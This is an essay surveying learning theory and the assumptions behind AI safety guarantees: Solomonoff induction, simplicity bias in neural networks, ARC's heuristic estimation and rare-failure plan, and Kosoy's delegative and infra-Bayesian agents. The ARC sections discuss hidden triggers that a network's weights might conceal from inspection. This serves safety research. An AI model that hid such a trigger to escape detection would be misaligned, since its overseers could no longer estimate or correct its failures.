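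A deeper objection is that the argument for simplicity is circular. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs the argument as saying that Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity and are provably reliable, so a preference for simplicity is reliable. But these predictors are exactly the weighted averages, with any computable weights, over all processes whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. A predictor that gives a very long program a weight of 0.9 is still a Solomonoff predictor, on a suitable universal computer. The predictors are reliable because the true process belongs to the class and every process in the class has some weight. The proof therefore assumes realizability again, for an enormous class, and does not use simplicity.

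*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* defends the opposite view. It assumes only that some program computes our world and, since we don't know which, treats the program as random code on a universal computer. It then derives a preference for simple worlds. This is coherent, but "random code on this computer" is already a prior over worlds, and another computer gives another prior. Some uneven weighting is unavoidable anyway, since at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001 or more. The hard part is explaining why simple hypotheses should be among them.

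Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no program can be reliable on all computable sequences. Given any prediction program, one can build a computable sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the program gives a probability of at most one half. The program then loses at least 1 bit at every step. The argument fails for Solomonoff's predictor only because that predictor isn't computable. Users could approximate it, but with any computable rule for when to stop, the approximation is an ordinary program to which Putnam's argument applies.

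Even if the world is computable, learning may be impossible in practice. For example, an encryption device can produce random-looking bits from a 256-bit key. A short program generates these bits, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon predict them almost perfectly. But if the encryption is secure, no fast learner can predict them much better than chance.

### Locality, symmetry and low order

Physics offers a more specific reason for optimism. A greyscale photograph with a million pixels and 256 shades has 256^1,000,000 possible versions. An arbitrary rule for the probability that a photograph shows a cat would need a separate number for each. Yet networks with thousands or millions of weights classify photographs well. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, attribute this partly to the laws that produce the data. In physics, the negative logarithm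 of a state's probability corresponds to its energy, and the formula for the energy usually has three properties:

- *Low order*: it is a polynomial of degree 2 to 4, so each term involves only a few variables.
- *Locality*: things directly affect only their immediate neighbours.
- *Symmetry*: the same formula applies at every place and time.

For example, suppose a microphone records air pressure at 1,000 successive moments. Without restrictions, the formula could have infinitely many coefficients. If its degree is 2, it has 501,501. If only neighbouring moments interact, a few thousand remain. If the formula is also the same at every moment, Lin and colleagues need only 3.

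They also explain why many layers help. The world often produces data in steps, as when an animal's shape and posture determine a picture, which a camera then crops and blurs. A deep network can reverse such a process one step at a time. Depth can also greatly reduce the number of units needed. For example, a network can multiply two numbers with 4 units, so it can multiply 16 numbers with 60 units by multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs, and so on. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2^16 = 65,536 units for the same task.

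This argument excludes almost all imaginable worlds, and its premises have strong support from physics. But Lin and colleagues ask only whether a small network for the task exists. Training must also find that network, and the hardness results show that finding a short rule can be much harder than writing it down. Lin and colleagues also warn that locality has to be checked case by case. If some variables of a simple system are hidden, or if people observe only complicated functions of them, the remaining data generally look complicated. For drawings, text and music, they expect only that the data resemble natural data more than random functions, which is plausible but much weaker than a description with 3 coefficients.

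Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, doubt that the simple formulas of physics explain image recognition, and look at measurements of images instead. In the 1990s Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The variation in brightness followed a power law, so the photographs had similar statistics at every magnification. Levi and Oz later found similar power laws in standard image collections, including pictures of manufactured objects. Nearby pixels also tend to have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects. These facts are better evidence about images than an argument from particle physics because researchers can check them without training a classifier.

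### A preference for simplicity in neural networks

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) combines the idea of simplicity with experiments on networks. Almost no random data are compressible; at most about two in a million random files can be shortened by 20 bits or more. But in real datasets, a trained network, together with corrections for its mistakes, often describes the labels in far fewer bits than a plain list does.

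Goldblum and colleagues then show that networks favour simple patterns even outside the domain they were designed for. They turned tables about topics such as airline delays into pictures, with one pixel per column, and trained an image network on them. It predicted well although neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and a bound based on compression explained most of its performance. They also generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that the language model GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that generates it. GPT-3 might have learned this bias from human text, but untrained copies of the older GPT-2 also favoured repetitive sequences.

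An experiment that varies the preference for simplicity gives stronger evidence that it matters. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on rules with seven yes/no features, which allow 128 possible inputs and 2^128 possible rules. The networks were trained on 64 of the inputs and tested on the rest, so 2^64 rules fitted the training data perfectly. Choosing one of these at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks did much better when the true rule was simple. Increasing the spread of the starting weights weakened the preference for simplicity, and the error on simple rules rose considerably. On very complex rules, the networks did badly with either spread.

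The preference for simple rules has to be surprisingly strong, because the number of rules with complexity K grows like 2^K. If an untrained network produces each of them with a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability falls only like 2^(−0.9K), the network is 2^8 = 256 times as likely to produce a rule of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20. The weakened preference wasn't enough, even though it still made the simplest rules about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule.

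These results describe the learner, but the random-label experiment showed that an explanation must also refer to the data. Goldblum and colleagues accept this, saying that an untrained model can guess well if the true sequences also tend to be simple. Their evidence that real data are simple comes from existing datasets. People usually collect labels for tasks they expect to be predictable, so these datasets aren't a fair sample of all the problems someone might give a learner.

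Mingard and colleagues reason in the other direction. They infer from the success of neural networks in science that the networks' inductive biases must reflect something deep about nature. That may well be true. But anyone who then uses nature's simplicity to predict that networks will succeed is indirectly extrapolating from the networks' past success.

### Norton and local facts

John Norton, from whom Schurz and Thorn borrowed, rejects the search for a general rule of induction. He calls his theory "material" because he thinks facts about each subject justify the inferences we make about it. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all bismuth does. But we can't infer that all wax melts at 91°C from a few samples that do, even though the inference has the same form. Bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally share their melting point, while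 "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

Batterman and Woodward similarly deny that, in machine learning, any single ranking of hypotheses by simplicity could guide generalisation in every domain. A preference for smooth functions works for photographs because brightness usually changes gradually. Tables lack this structure, and the studies Batterman and Woodward cite found that neural networks did worse on them than methods based on decision trees.

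This finding is compatible with the success of the image network on tables, because a general preference for simplicity can beat guessing almost everywhere even if a method suited to the domain does better. Goldblum and colleagues also count tabular data among the areas moving towards transformers, the architecture behind language models. The gap between networks and trees may therefore be partly due to the network designs used in those studies.

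In practice, Norton's theory implies that justifying a learner means finding the fact that makes its bias suitable. For Epic's sepsis model, one would need facts about how sepsis develops and how hospitals record it. Like the model-relative view, the theory does not resolve Hume's regress. It also provides no justification when nobody knows the relevant facts, which is often why people use machine learning.

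### The exchange between Demski and Shah

Two AI alignment researchers, Abram Demski and Rohin Shah, debated online whether learning theory can make a realistic assumption about the whole world. Shah had said in a talk that he didn't expect formal learning theory to be relevant to alignment. Demski agreed about the classical theory but had hopes for infra-Bayesianism, a newer theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy.

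Shah's main complaint was that existing theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, given that the same networks can memorise random labels. He argued that an explanation needs some assumption about the real world, and that theorists seem reluctant to make one. He didn't think infra-Bayesianism included an interesting one either.

Demski replied that finding realistic assumptions was the whole point of infra-Bayesianism. It uses *partial models*, which describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. Even if no usable model describes reality completely, a usable model may describe part of it. Demski said this is still an assumption, because not all worlds can be usefully described this way, but it is weaker than the usual one.

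Shah suggested that every world might have partial models if they needn't be useful, since the theorems didn't seem to depend on usefulness. Demski first gave the example of a world that computes what an infra-Bayesian learner expects and does the opposite. The example shows that the theory assumes something, but he admitted that it isn't very illuminating.

His better answer was that Solomonoff's method considers models of the entire universe, whereas people and neural networks manage with fast models far smaller than the universe. This works because simple low-level rules often produce simple high-level behaviour. For example, a thermostat controls a room's temperature without tracking its 10^27 or so molecules. We might have lived in a universe where predicting anything required modelling every particle, though Demski wasn't sure that such a universe is even logically possible, since it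 is hard to imagine one in which anybody could build a computer.

He also explained that, under the theorems, if believing some partial model would secure an agent a certain reward, the agent will eventually do at least that well. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the world has an accurate partial model that secures a good reward.

Shah said he was "pretty convinced". He restated the assumption as the claim that some partial model describes the world well enough to prove a non-vacuous regret bound, and agreed that this was reasonable. He said his complaint had been about attempts to explain generalisation in neural networks, not about all theory. He still saw little progress in the current work towards making AI systems pursue the right objectives in new situations, and said only that infra-Bayesianism might eventually help.

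Demski thus established that theorists can state a plausible assumption about the world, but neither Demski nor Shah proved that it holds or named a partial model that would make an AI system safe. Demski only conjectured that networks may work for related reasons. Shah's version of the assumption, that the world is such that a useful theorem applies to it, is also close to the conclusion it is meant to support.

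The assumption's independent support comes from the argument from scale, which has considerable merit. But simple large-scale behaviour, though common in physics, isn't guaranteed. Lin and colleagues warn that leaving out variables usually makes a simple system look complicated, and a partial model leaves out nearly all of them.

Small-scale details can matter even when a single number describes large-scale behavior. Batterman and Woodward describe a block made of alternating layers of a heat conductor and an insulator. On a large scale, heat flow in a given direction depends on one number, the block's effective conductivity in that direction. Suppose the layers are equally thick and have conductivities of 100 and 1. The effective conductivity along the layers is their ordinary average, 50.5, but across the layers it is about 2. Someone who knew only the proportions of the two materials could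 be wrong by a factor of about 25.

### What makes a plausibility argument good

These arguments suggest four criteria for judging a reason to believe an unproved assumption.

An assumption that the world is learnable should rule something out. The claim that some partial model of the world exists excludes nothing until someone specifies what the model must achieve. The support for the assumption should also be independent of the conclusion. It is circular to infer that nature is simple from the success of neural networks and then use that simplicity to predict more success. Since few assumptions hold exactly, the argument should establish how far this one can fail before the guarantee no longer holds, and it should cover the setting where people will use the system.

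| Argument | Rules something out? | Independent support? | Says how far it may fail? | Covers the intended setting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world is computable | Very little | Little | Yes | No, nobody can run the predictor |
| Physical laws are local, symmetric and of low order | Almost all worlds | Yes, from physics | No | Some physical data, case by case |
| Real data are simple, as networks expect | Complex patterns | Partly, from compression | Partly, in small experiments | Tasks like those tested |
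| Local facts license the inference | Depends on the fact | Often, from the science concerned | Depends on the fact | One domain at a time |
| Useful partial models exist | Worlds that need full detail | Partly, from physics | No | Claimed for most settings, not shown |

Solomonoff's argument does well on the third criterion because its bound holds on every sequence, including those no computer could generate. Even when the best 1,000-bit program makes errors, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 1,000 bits more than that program. The arguments from physics and from partial models rule out more, but neither gives a comparable bound.

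No general argument meets all four criteria, but a local one can. Suppose the developers of a warehouse robot assume that parcels stay where the robot puts them. This assumption rules out a warehouse where workers constantly rearrange the shelves. Gravity and friction support the assumption, as do inventory records from before the robot arrived. If one parcel in 1,000 moves anyway and the robot makes 500 trips a day, the robot wastes about one trip every two days. The records come from the building where the robot will work, so they cover the intended setting until the company changes how its staff use the shelves.

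## Rules for heuristic reasoning where proof is missing

Even with a good local argument, people must still judge how much each fact should count. Logicians removed such judgement from proofs by writing rules exact enough for a computer to apply. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, is looking for similar rules for arguments that fall short of proof.

### The presumption of independence

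ARC starts from the way mathematicians estimate what they can't prove. Among the numbers up to N, roughly one in ln N is prime. Nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if the two events were unrelated, it would happen for about one x in (ln N)². In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) call the rule behind this estimate the *presumption of independence*. You multiply the probabilities of two events if you know of no connection between them, and correct the result when you find one.

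If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of x and x + 1 is always even, yet before any correction the rule predicts as many of these pairs as pairs that differ by 2.

### Counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula

The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many solutions a 3-SAT formula has. Take 20 variables and 100 random clauses, each with three different variables, and let a coin toss decide whether to negate each one. A clause rules out one of the eight settings of its variables, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. If the clauses are unrelated, the expected number of satisfying assignments is

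2^20 × (7/8)^100 ≈ 1.7.

Clauses that share a variable are not independent. A random assignment satisfies both "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or x₄ or x₅" with probability 78.1%, rather than the 76.6% expected if they were independent, because setting x₁ to true satisfies both at once. If the second clause contains "not x₁" in place of x₁, the probability is 75%.

On average, each variable occurs in 15 clauses. Suppose that x₁ occurs 12 times without negation and 3 times with it. If x₁ is true, it satisfies 12 of these clauses, and each of the other three holds with probability 3/4. If x₁ is false, it satisfies only 3, and the other 12 each hold with probability 3/4. Treating the clauses as otherwise unrelated, the probability that all 15 hold is

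½ × (3/4)^3 + ½ × (3/4)^12 ≈ 0.227,

compared with (7/8)^15 ≈ 0.135 before. This raises the estimate from 1.7 to 2.8 solutions. If x₁ occurred 8 times without negation and 7 times with it, the estimate would fall to 1.4.

Another discovery could reduce the estimate to zero. Suppose eight of the clauses use the same three variables and cover all eight patterns of negation. Every assignment violates exactly one of these clauses, so the formula has no solution. If the clauses were independent, about a third of all assignments would satisfy all eight.

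Even without such a pattern, an expected count of about 1.7 solutions doesn't prove that a solution exists. If each assignment were a solution independently of the others, 19% of random formulas would still have none. But solutions cluster. An assignment that differs from a solution in one variable has an 11% chance of being a solution too, compared with 1.6 in a million for an arbitrary assignment. The average could therefore be 1.7 even if most formulas had no solution and the rest had several.

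Christiano and colleagues distinguish this uncertainty, which they call *chance*, from *defeasibility*, the possibility that someone will notice a new connection and change the estimate completely. The 19% reflects only chance and does not account for possible connections among eight clauses that nobody has compared.

### What a heuristic estimator would have to do

A *heuristic estimator* is a program that receives a description of a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. A proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator always gives an answer and revises it as arguments come in. Christiano and colleagues want it to have six properties:

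- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- If one of the arguments proves that a quantity can't be negative, its estimate isn't negative.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of X × Y is the product of their estimates.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that has all these properties. Their best attempt, *cumulant propagation*, tracks averages, correlations between pairs of quantities and interactions within larger groups, and treats every correlation or interaction it hasn't computed as zero. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has a correlation of 0.9 with both X and Z. If the method hasn't computed the correlation between X and Z, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 7.2 = −1.2, although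 a square can't be negative. Assuming a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 between X and Z would fix this case. For interactions within larger groups, Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix that avoids an exponential slowdown.

The list leaves out a seventh property, that every new argument brings the estimate closer to the truth, because no estimator could have it. A valid argument can mislead if someone selects it to do so, and letting two opponents argue doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a sum has 9,000 terms, each of which is 2 with probability one third and −1 otherwise, so the estimate starts at 0. Two debaters take turns revealing one term each. One wants a high estimate and reveals a 2 every time. The other wants a low estimate but can only reveal −1s. After about 3,000 turns each, the estimate is near 3,000, although the true sum is usually within 270 of zero. A user therefore has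 to know how someone chose the arguments as well as what the arguments are.

### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when a heuristic estimate turns out to be badly wrong, there is always a reason that someone could find, at least when the error would otherwise be an outrageous coincidence. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but if 3 made up 11% of the digits, mathematicians would expect an explanation.

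Jacob Hilton of ARC says that the principle doesn't require a reason for every smaller coincidence. Ten bits are enough to specify 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true by chance. The principle requires a reason only when such coincidences are much more common than chance predicts.

Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for *reversible circuits*, which map 3n-bit inputs to 3n-bit outputs so that no two inputs share an output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, about 1,024 would also end in ten zeros, and the probability that none did would be about 10^−445.

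ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program for which every circuit with this property has a reasonably short explanation that the program accepts, while 99% of random circuits have no explanation that it accepts. The program may accept a few circuits that lack the property, so an accepted explanation doesn't prove that a circuit has it. If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every 3-SAT formula without a solution has a short, easily checked proof that it has none. Most theorists doubt this.

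Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC thinks that, if it is true, the usual axioms of mathematics probably can't prove it, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Refuting any of those versions would therefore show that the conjecture or the assumption is false. The conjecture lacks the long record of failed attacks that even the refuted hardness conjectures had. ARC says a refutation might lead it to stop believing that neural networks are explainable and to change direction.

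### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a program's average output is to run it on many random inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, conjectures that reasoning about the program's structure can always do at least as well. This is the *matching sampling principle*. For each type of program, such as a network with a given architecture, it claims that there is an estimator, and for each setting of the program's parameters an explanation of roughly the same length as the parameters. With this explanation, the estimator must meet three requirements for any number of samples N:

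1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the program on N random inputs.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than that of averaging the N outputs.
3. It is *mechanistic*.

The second requirement averages over many randomly chosen questions about the program, because with only one question, the explanation could contain the answer.

Random sampling meets the first two requirements, so only the third, that the estimator be "mechanistic", rules it out. ARC has no formal definition of this term. Roughly, it means that the estimator may not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble those it has. Suppose a program has 2^30 possible inputs and there is no known reason for its average output to differ from 0. If the output is 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100/2^30, unless there is an explanation of why the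 other outputs should be 1 too.

ARC believes the principle because of the no-coincidence principle. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple argument predicts 50%, about 10,000 samples will reveal the difference. Either some structure in the circuit causes the difference, and the explanation can describe that structure, or the difference is an accident in a small part of the circuit. For example, if the output depends on only ten input bits, the explanation can identify those bits and the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations.

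So far, ARC has met its own standard mainly for random programs. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) applies cumulant propagation one layer at a time to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit of one layer connects to every unit of the next. For networks with random weights and n units per layer, the method needs only about 1/n as many arithmetic operations as sampling when n is large. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes reached the same accuracy as sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. The saving in time is less clear because, according to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), most of the running time goes into steps that account for only a small share of the operations.

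Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, estimate the number of solutions of random 3-SAT formulas in a similar way. Their estimator goes through the clauses one by one and keeps a simplified description of which assignments satisfy all the clauses so far. It combines this description exactly with the next clause, then discards the details least likely to matter for the remaining clauses. This accounts for connections among many variables, whereas the correction for x₁ dealt with only one variable.

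ARC also hoped to replace the vague third requirement with an exact one. The squared errors of sampling after one sample, two samples and so on add up to infinity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, and found such estimators for several problems, including random 3-SAT. But on 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. It disproves one form of the conjecture and makes the main form very likely false.

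Hilton and colleagues regard this as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which is reasonable because the principle requires less. But the result leaves no exact substitute for the word "mechanistic", and until ARC finds one, nobody can refute the principle as cleanly.

### Rare failures in a neural network

ARC's practical aim is to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing. Suppose a second program labels an output of the system catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

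Matching the squared error of sampling isn't enough for this purpose, because if a failure has a probability of one in a million, a guess of zero has a squared error of 10^−12, and sampling needs a million runs to do as well. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes the same point about a combination lock, where guessing that it practically never opens is almost exactly right and takes no work. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every program to do much better on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. The direct evidence comes from random networks, where Hilton's method used about as much arithmetic as N samples and sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. Sampling is practically useless for probabilities that small.

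The obvious danger is that the conditions are connected in a way nobody has noticed. Suppose that one input in a billion contains a trigger that makes all three hold at once. The true probability is then about 10^−9, a billion times the estimate. The trigger makes each condition only 0.1% more common, and measuring a condition's frequency that precisely would take about 10^12 samples. A missed connection between two common events would usually distort the estimate much less, because the product of their probabilities isn't so small to begin with.

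ARC's reply is that the estimator should learn about such triggers from the training process. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the plan:

1. Watch the training and record each new structure as the network acquires it.
2. Turn these records into an explanation for the estimator.
3. Estimate the probability of a catastrophe for the inputs expected in use.
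4. Train the network further to reduce this estimate.

Inspecting the finished network might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights might hide a trigger in the same way. ARC conjectures that building the explanation during training instead would take no more computation than the training itself, so the total computation would at most roughly double.

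The third step also needs a description of real inputs, which nobody can deduce from the weights. The ARC researcher accepts ordinary sampling here because nature has not been shaped to fool a model's developers, as the model itself may have been by training. The estimate would therefore still depend on future inputs resembling the sample.

Another objection is that the next argument may overturn any heuristic estimate. Christiano and colleagues use two cases of Fermat's last theorem to show how much the effect of further arguments can vary. A simple estimate gives a 2.8% chance that some pair of positive fourth powers adds up to another fourth power. Four successive corrections changed it to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. For cubes, the same method gives a 100% chance of a solution. But closer analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and since there are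 no small ones, the probability falls to zero.

ARC claims only that when one of its estimates fails, a better argument would explain why. This is a good reason to keep looking for such arguments, but it doesn't much help a developer who must decide whether to release a system before anyone has found them. The estimates also don't meet one of the criteria for a good plausibility argument, because they give no indication of how far their independence assumptions may fail.

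There is also still no general estimator. The matching sampling principle at least lets ARC work on one type of program at a time and compare each method with sampling. But the plan for rare failures depends on turning the structure of a trained network into an explanation. The ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. He writes that continued failure on simple models "will be a huge red flag".

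## Assumptions behind proposed safety guarantees for AI agents

ARC tries to estimate how often a system will fail. Other researchers try to prove that an AI agent, a system that pursues goals through a series of actions, will meet a chosen standard. Such theorems have come from Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, work on debate between AI systems, and Yoshua Bengio's proposal for bounding the probability of harm. Each programme drops an unrealistic assumption of ordinary learning theory but relies on other assumptions that need their own justification.

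### Why traps defeat ordinary guarantees

Suppose a robot in a chemical plant has to open one of two unlabelled valves. One starts production, which earns a reward of 1 per hour. The other floods the plant, which then never earns anything again. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state like the flooded plant a *trap*, meaning that the agent's regret grows in proportion to time whatever it does afterwards.

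In world 1, the left valve starts production and the right valve floods the plant. In world 2, the effects are swapped. The robot sees exactly the same things in both worlds before it chooses.

1. In either world, a robot that knew the valves would earn T in T hours.
2. Let p be the probability that our robot opens the left valve. It can't tell the worlds apart, so p is the same in both.
3. Its expected regret is (1 − p)T in world 1 and pT in world 2.
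4. These add up to T, so the regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds.

Over 10,000 hours, every algorithm therefore has an expected regret of at least 5,000 in one of the two worlds. Exponential weights had a regret of at most 152 on 10,000 messages, but there a bad choice caused only one mistake and did not affect the next message. The robot learns which world it is in after an hour, when it is too late to use that knowledge. A good prior reduces the average regret, but even a robot that correctly assigns world 1 a probability of 99% has an average regret of T/100 over T hours, so its regret per hour does not shrink as T grows.

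Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most theorems avoid it by assuming that every mistake is recoverable or that the environment resets after each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best continuation from its current state, so a robot that floods the plant incurs no further regret for the lasting damage. According to Kosoy, algorithms with low regret by this measure, for general enough classes of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring at random. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake does too much harm.

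### Deferring to a trusted advisor

Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent hand a decision to an advisor, usually a person, and watch what the advisor does. If the plant's operator opens the left valve, the robot can conclude that the valve is safe before it observes any effect on the plant. This conclusion rests on the assumption that the operator never enters a trap.

In general, the agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's habits, and proceeds as follows:

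1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and follow the best plan under it for a fixed period.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action here under every hypothesis still in play. If so, act. If not, delegate.
3. Update the beliefs after each observation, and discard hypotheses that have become too improbable.
4. At the end of the period, draw again.

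Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret per round and the share of decisions it delegates both approach zero as it plans further ahead. Making the horizon 16 times as long halves the bound on average regret and doubles the bound on the number of delegations.

The theorem assumes that one of the N hypotheses is true and that there are finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every situation the advisor has at least some small fixed probability of taking a best action. An advisor who picks at random among safe actions can meet these conditions, so the agent can perform much better than its advisor. But with 100 hypotheses, 10 actions and a 10% chance of the best action, the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only for horizons of about 10^18 rounds or more, even if its unspecified constant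 is 1. Sharper bounds may be possible.

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, because a real agent rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent asks a mentor for help when a situation is too far from those it has already asked about. This works under an assumption they call *local generalization*: if the agent is in situation s and copies the action the mentor took in situation s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant times the distance between s and s′.

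Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption of local generalization with the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, they argue, a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding, but it must be able to detect unfamiliar situations. This defence shifts much of the difficulty to finding a measure of distance that reflects which differences matter. Plaut and colleagues can still point to a proof that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalization, even when the mentor follows a fairly simple rule.

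The number of requests for help over T decisions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) when each situation is described by n numbers. Ignoring constants, a million decisions require about 32,000 requests if n is 1 and 534,000 if n is 10. With n = 10, the share of decisions that need help falls to 1% only after 10^44 decisions.

A good track record cannot prove that the advisor is safe. A hospital can check its surgeons' records, but 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe only rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, and the theorem assumes a rate of zero. An agent can also magnify a small lapse by repeating it. Suppose the operator once skips a pressure check, and skipping it causes an explosion one time in 1,000. The robot may infer that skipping the check is safe, and after it has done so 1,000 times, the probability of at least one explosion is about 63%.

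Kosoy has since proposed a scheme in which the human user may sometimes enter traps but must judge short-term risks accurately. Suppose the user's behaviour carries at most a 1% risk of disaster in the next hour. If an AI samples five courses of action the user might take and chooses the best, its risk is at most 5%. The AI takes over only if the expected benefit outweighs the added risk. Testing whether a user judges risks accurately is easier than testing whether they never enter traps, at least for disasters common enough to leave records.

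### Partial models and worst-case value

Even with a perfect advisor, the delegation theorem assumes realizability. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) argue in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that this assumption fails when the environment contains agents as complex as the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H, and if Alice uses one that does, Bob's assumption about her is false.

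Agnostic guarantees are hard to get here. When an agent sees only the reward of the option it chose, its regret grows with the square root of the number of options, rather than with the logarithm, as it does for exponential weights. For a million policies and a million rounds, the bound is about a million, which is vacuous.

Infra-Bayesianism weakens the realizability assumption. Its hypotheses are partial models, which assign to each action a *convex* set of probability distributions over outcomes (one that contains all mixtures of its members). *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a version for repeated choices, in which an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen action's set in every round.

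For example, suppose a delivery robot can cross a yard or use a corridor. Under one partial model M, the yard route succeeds with probability 70%. The corridor route succeeds with a probability between 60% and 90%, depending on how people behave, and M gives no probabilities for their behaviour. The agent judges each action a by its worst case,

f(a) = the lowest expected reward under any distribution in M(a),

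which is 0.7 for the yard and 0.6 for the corridor. The value V of the model is the highest f(a), here 0.7. Regret over T rounds is TV minus the expected total reward. If M is true, a learner with low regret will average nearly 0.7 or better, even if people react to everything the robot has done before.

The learner doesn't need to know which model in its class is true, and several may be. If the corridor's success rate never falls below 80% and the class contains a model with that lower bound, the learner must also approach 0.8. Without such a model, the guarantee stays at 0.7 even if the corridor works 90% of the time. The assumption that needs support is therefore the one Demski put to Shah, that some usable partial model is both true and informative.

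*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds for a wide range of such problems. Its forecasting method resembles the bets against exchangeability. Each model has a bettor who bets against a market's forecasts, and a bettor with a true model profits whenever a forecast falls outside the set the model allows. The market conserves total wealth, so no bettor can keep profiting. With a million models, the squared errors add up to at most about 19 over the whole run, with 99% confidence, where each round's error is at most 1. Another bettor bets that rewards will be lower than forecast, which prevents excessive optimism.

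Appel and Kosoy apply this to reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Over T episodes, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 100 million episodes, the bound is about 7 million, or 7% of the maximum total if each episode is worth at most 1.

However, every episode starts afresh, so this bound doesn't cover traps that outlast an episode. The delegation theorem covers traps but requires a complete and correct hypothesis. An agent in the real world would need both kinds of protection at once, which neither theorem provides.

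Appel and Kosoy also leave computing time aside. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time learner with regret of about √T for a special case, in which choices and outcomes are points in balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the choice to the average outcome. The learner records which combinations it has seen, makes the choice with the best worst case, and revises its estimate when the average outcomes don't fit it. Their first bound was about T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved it.

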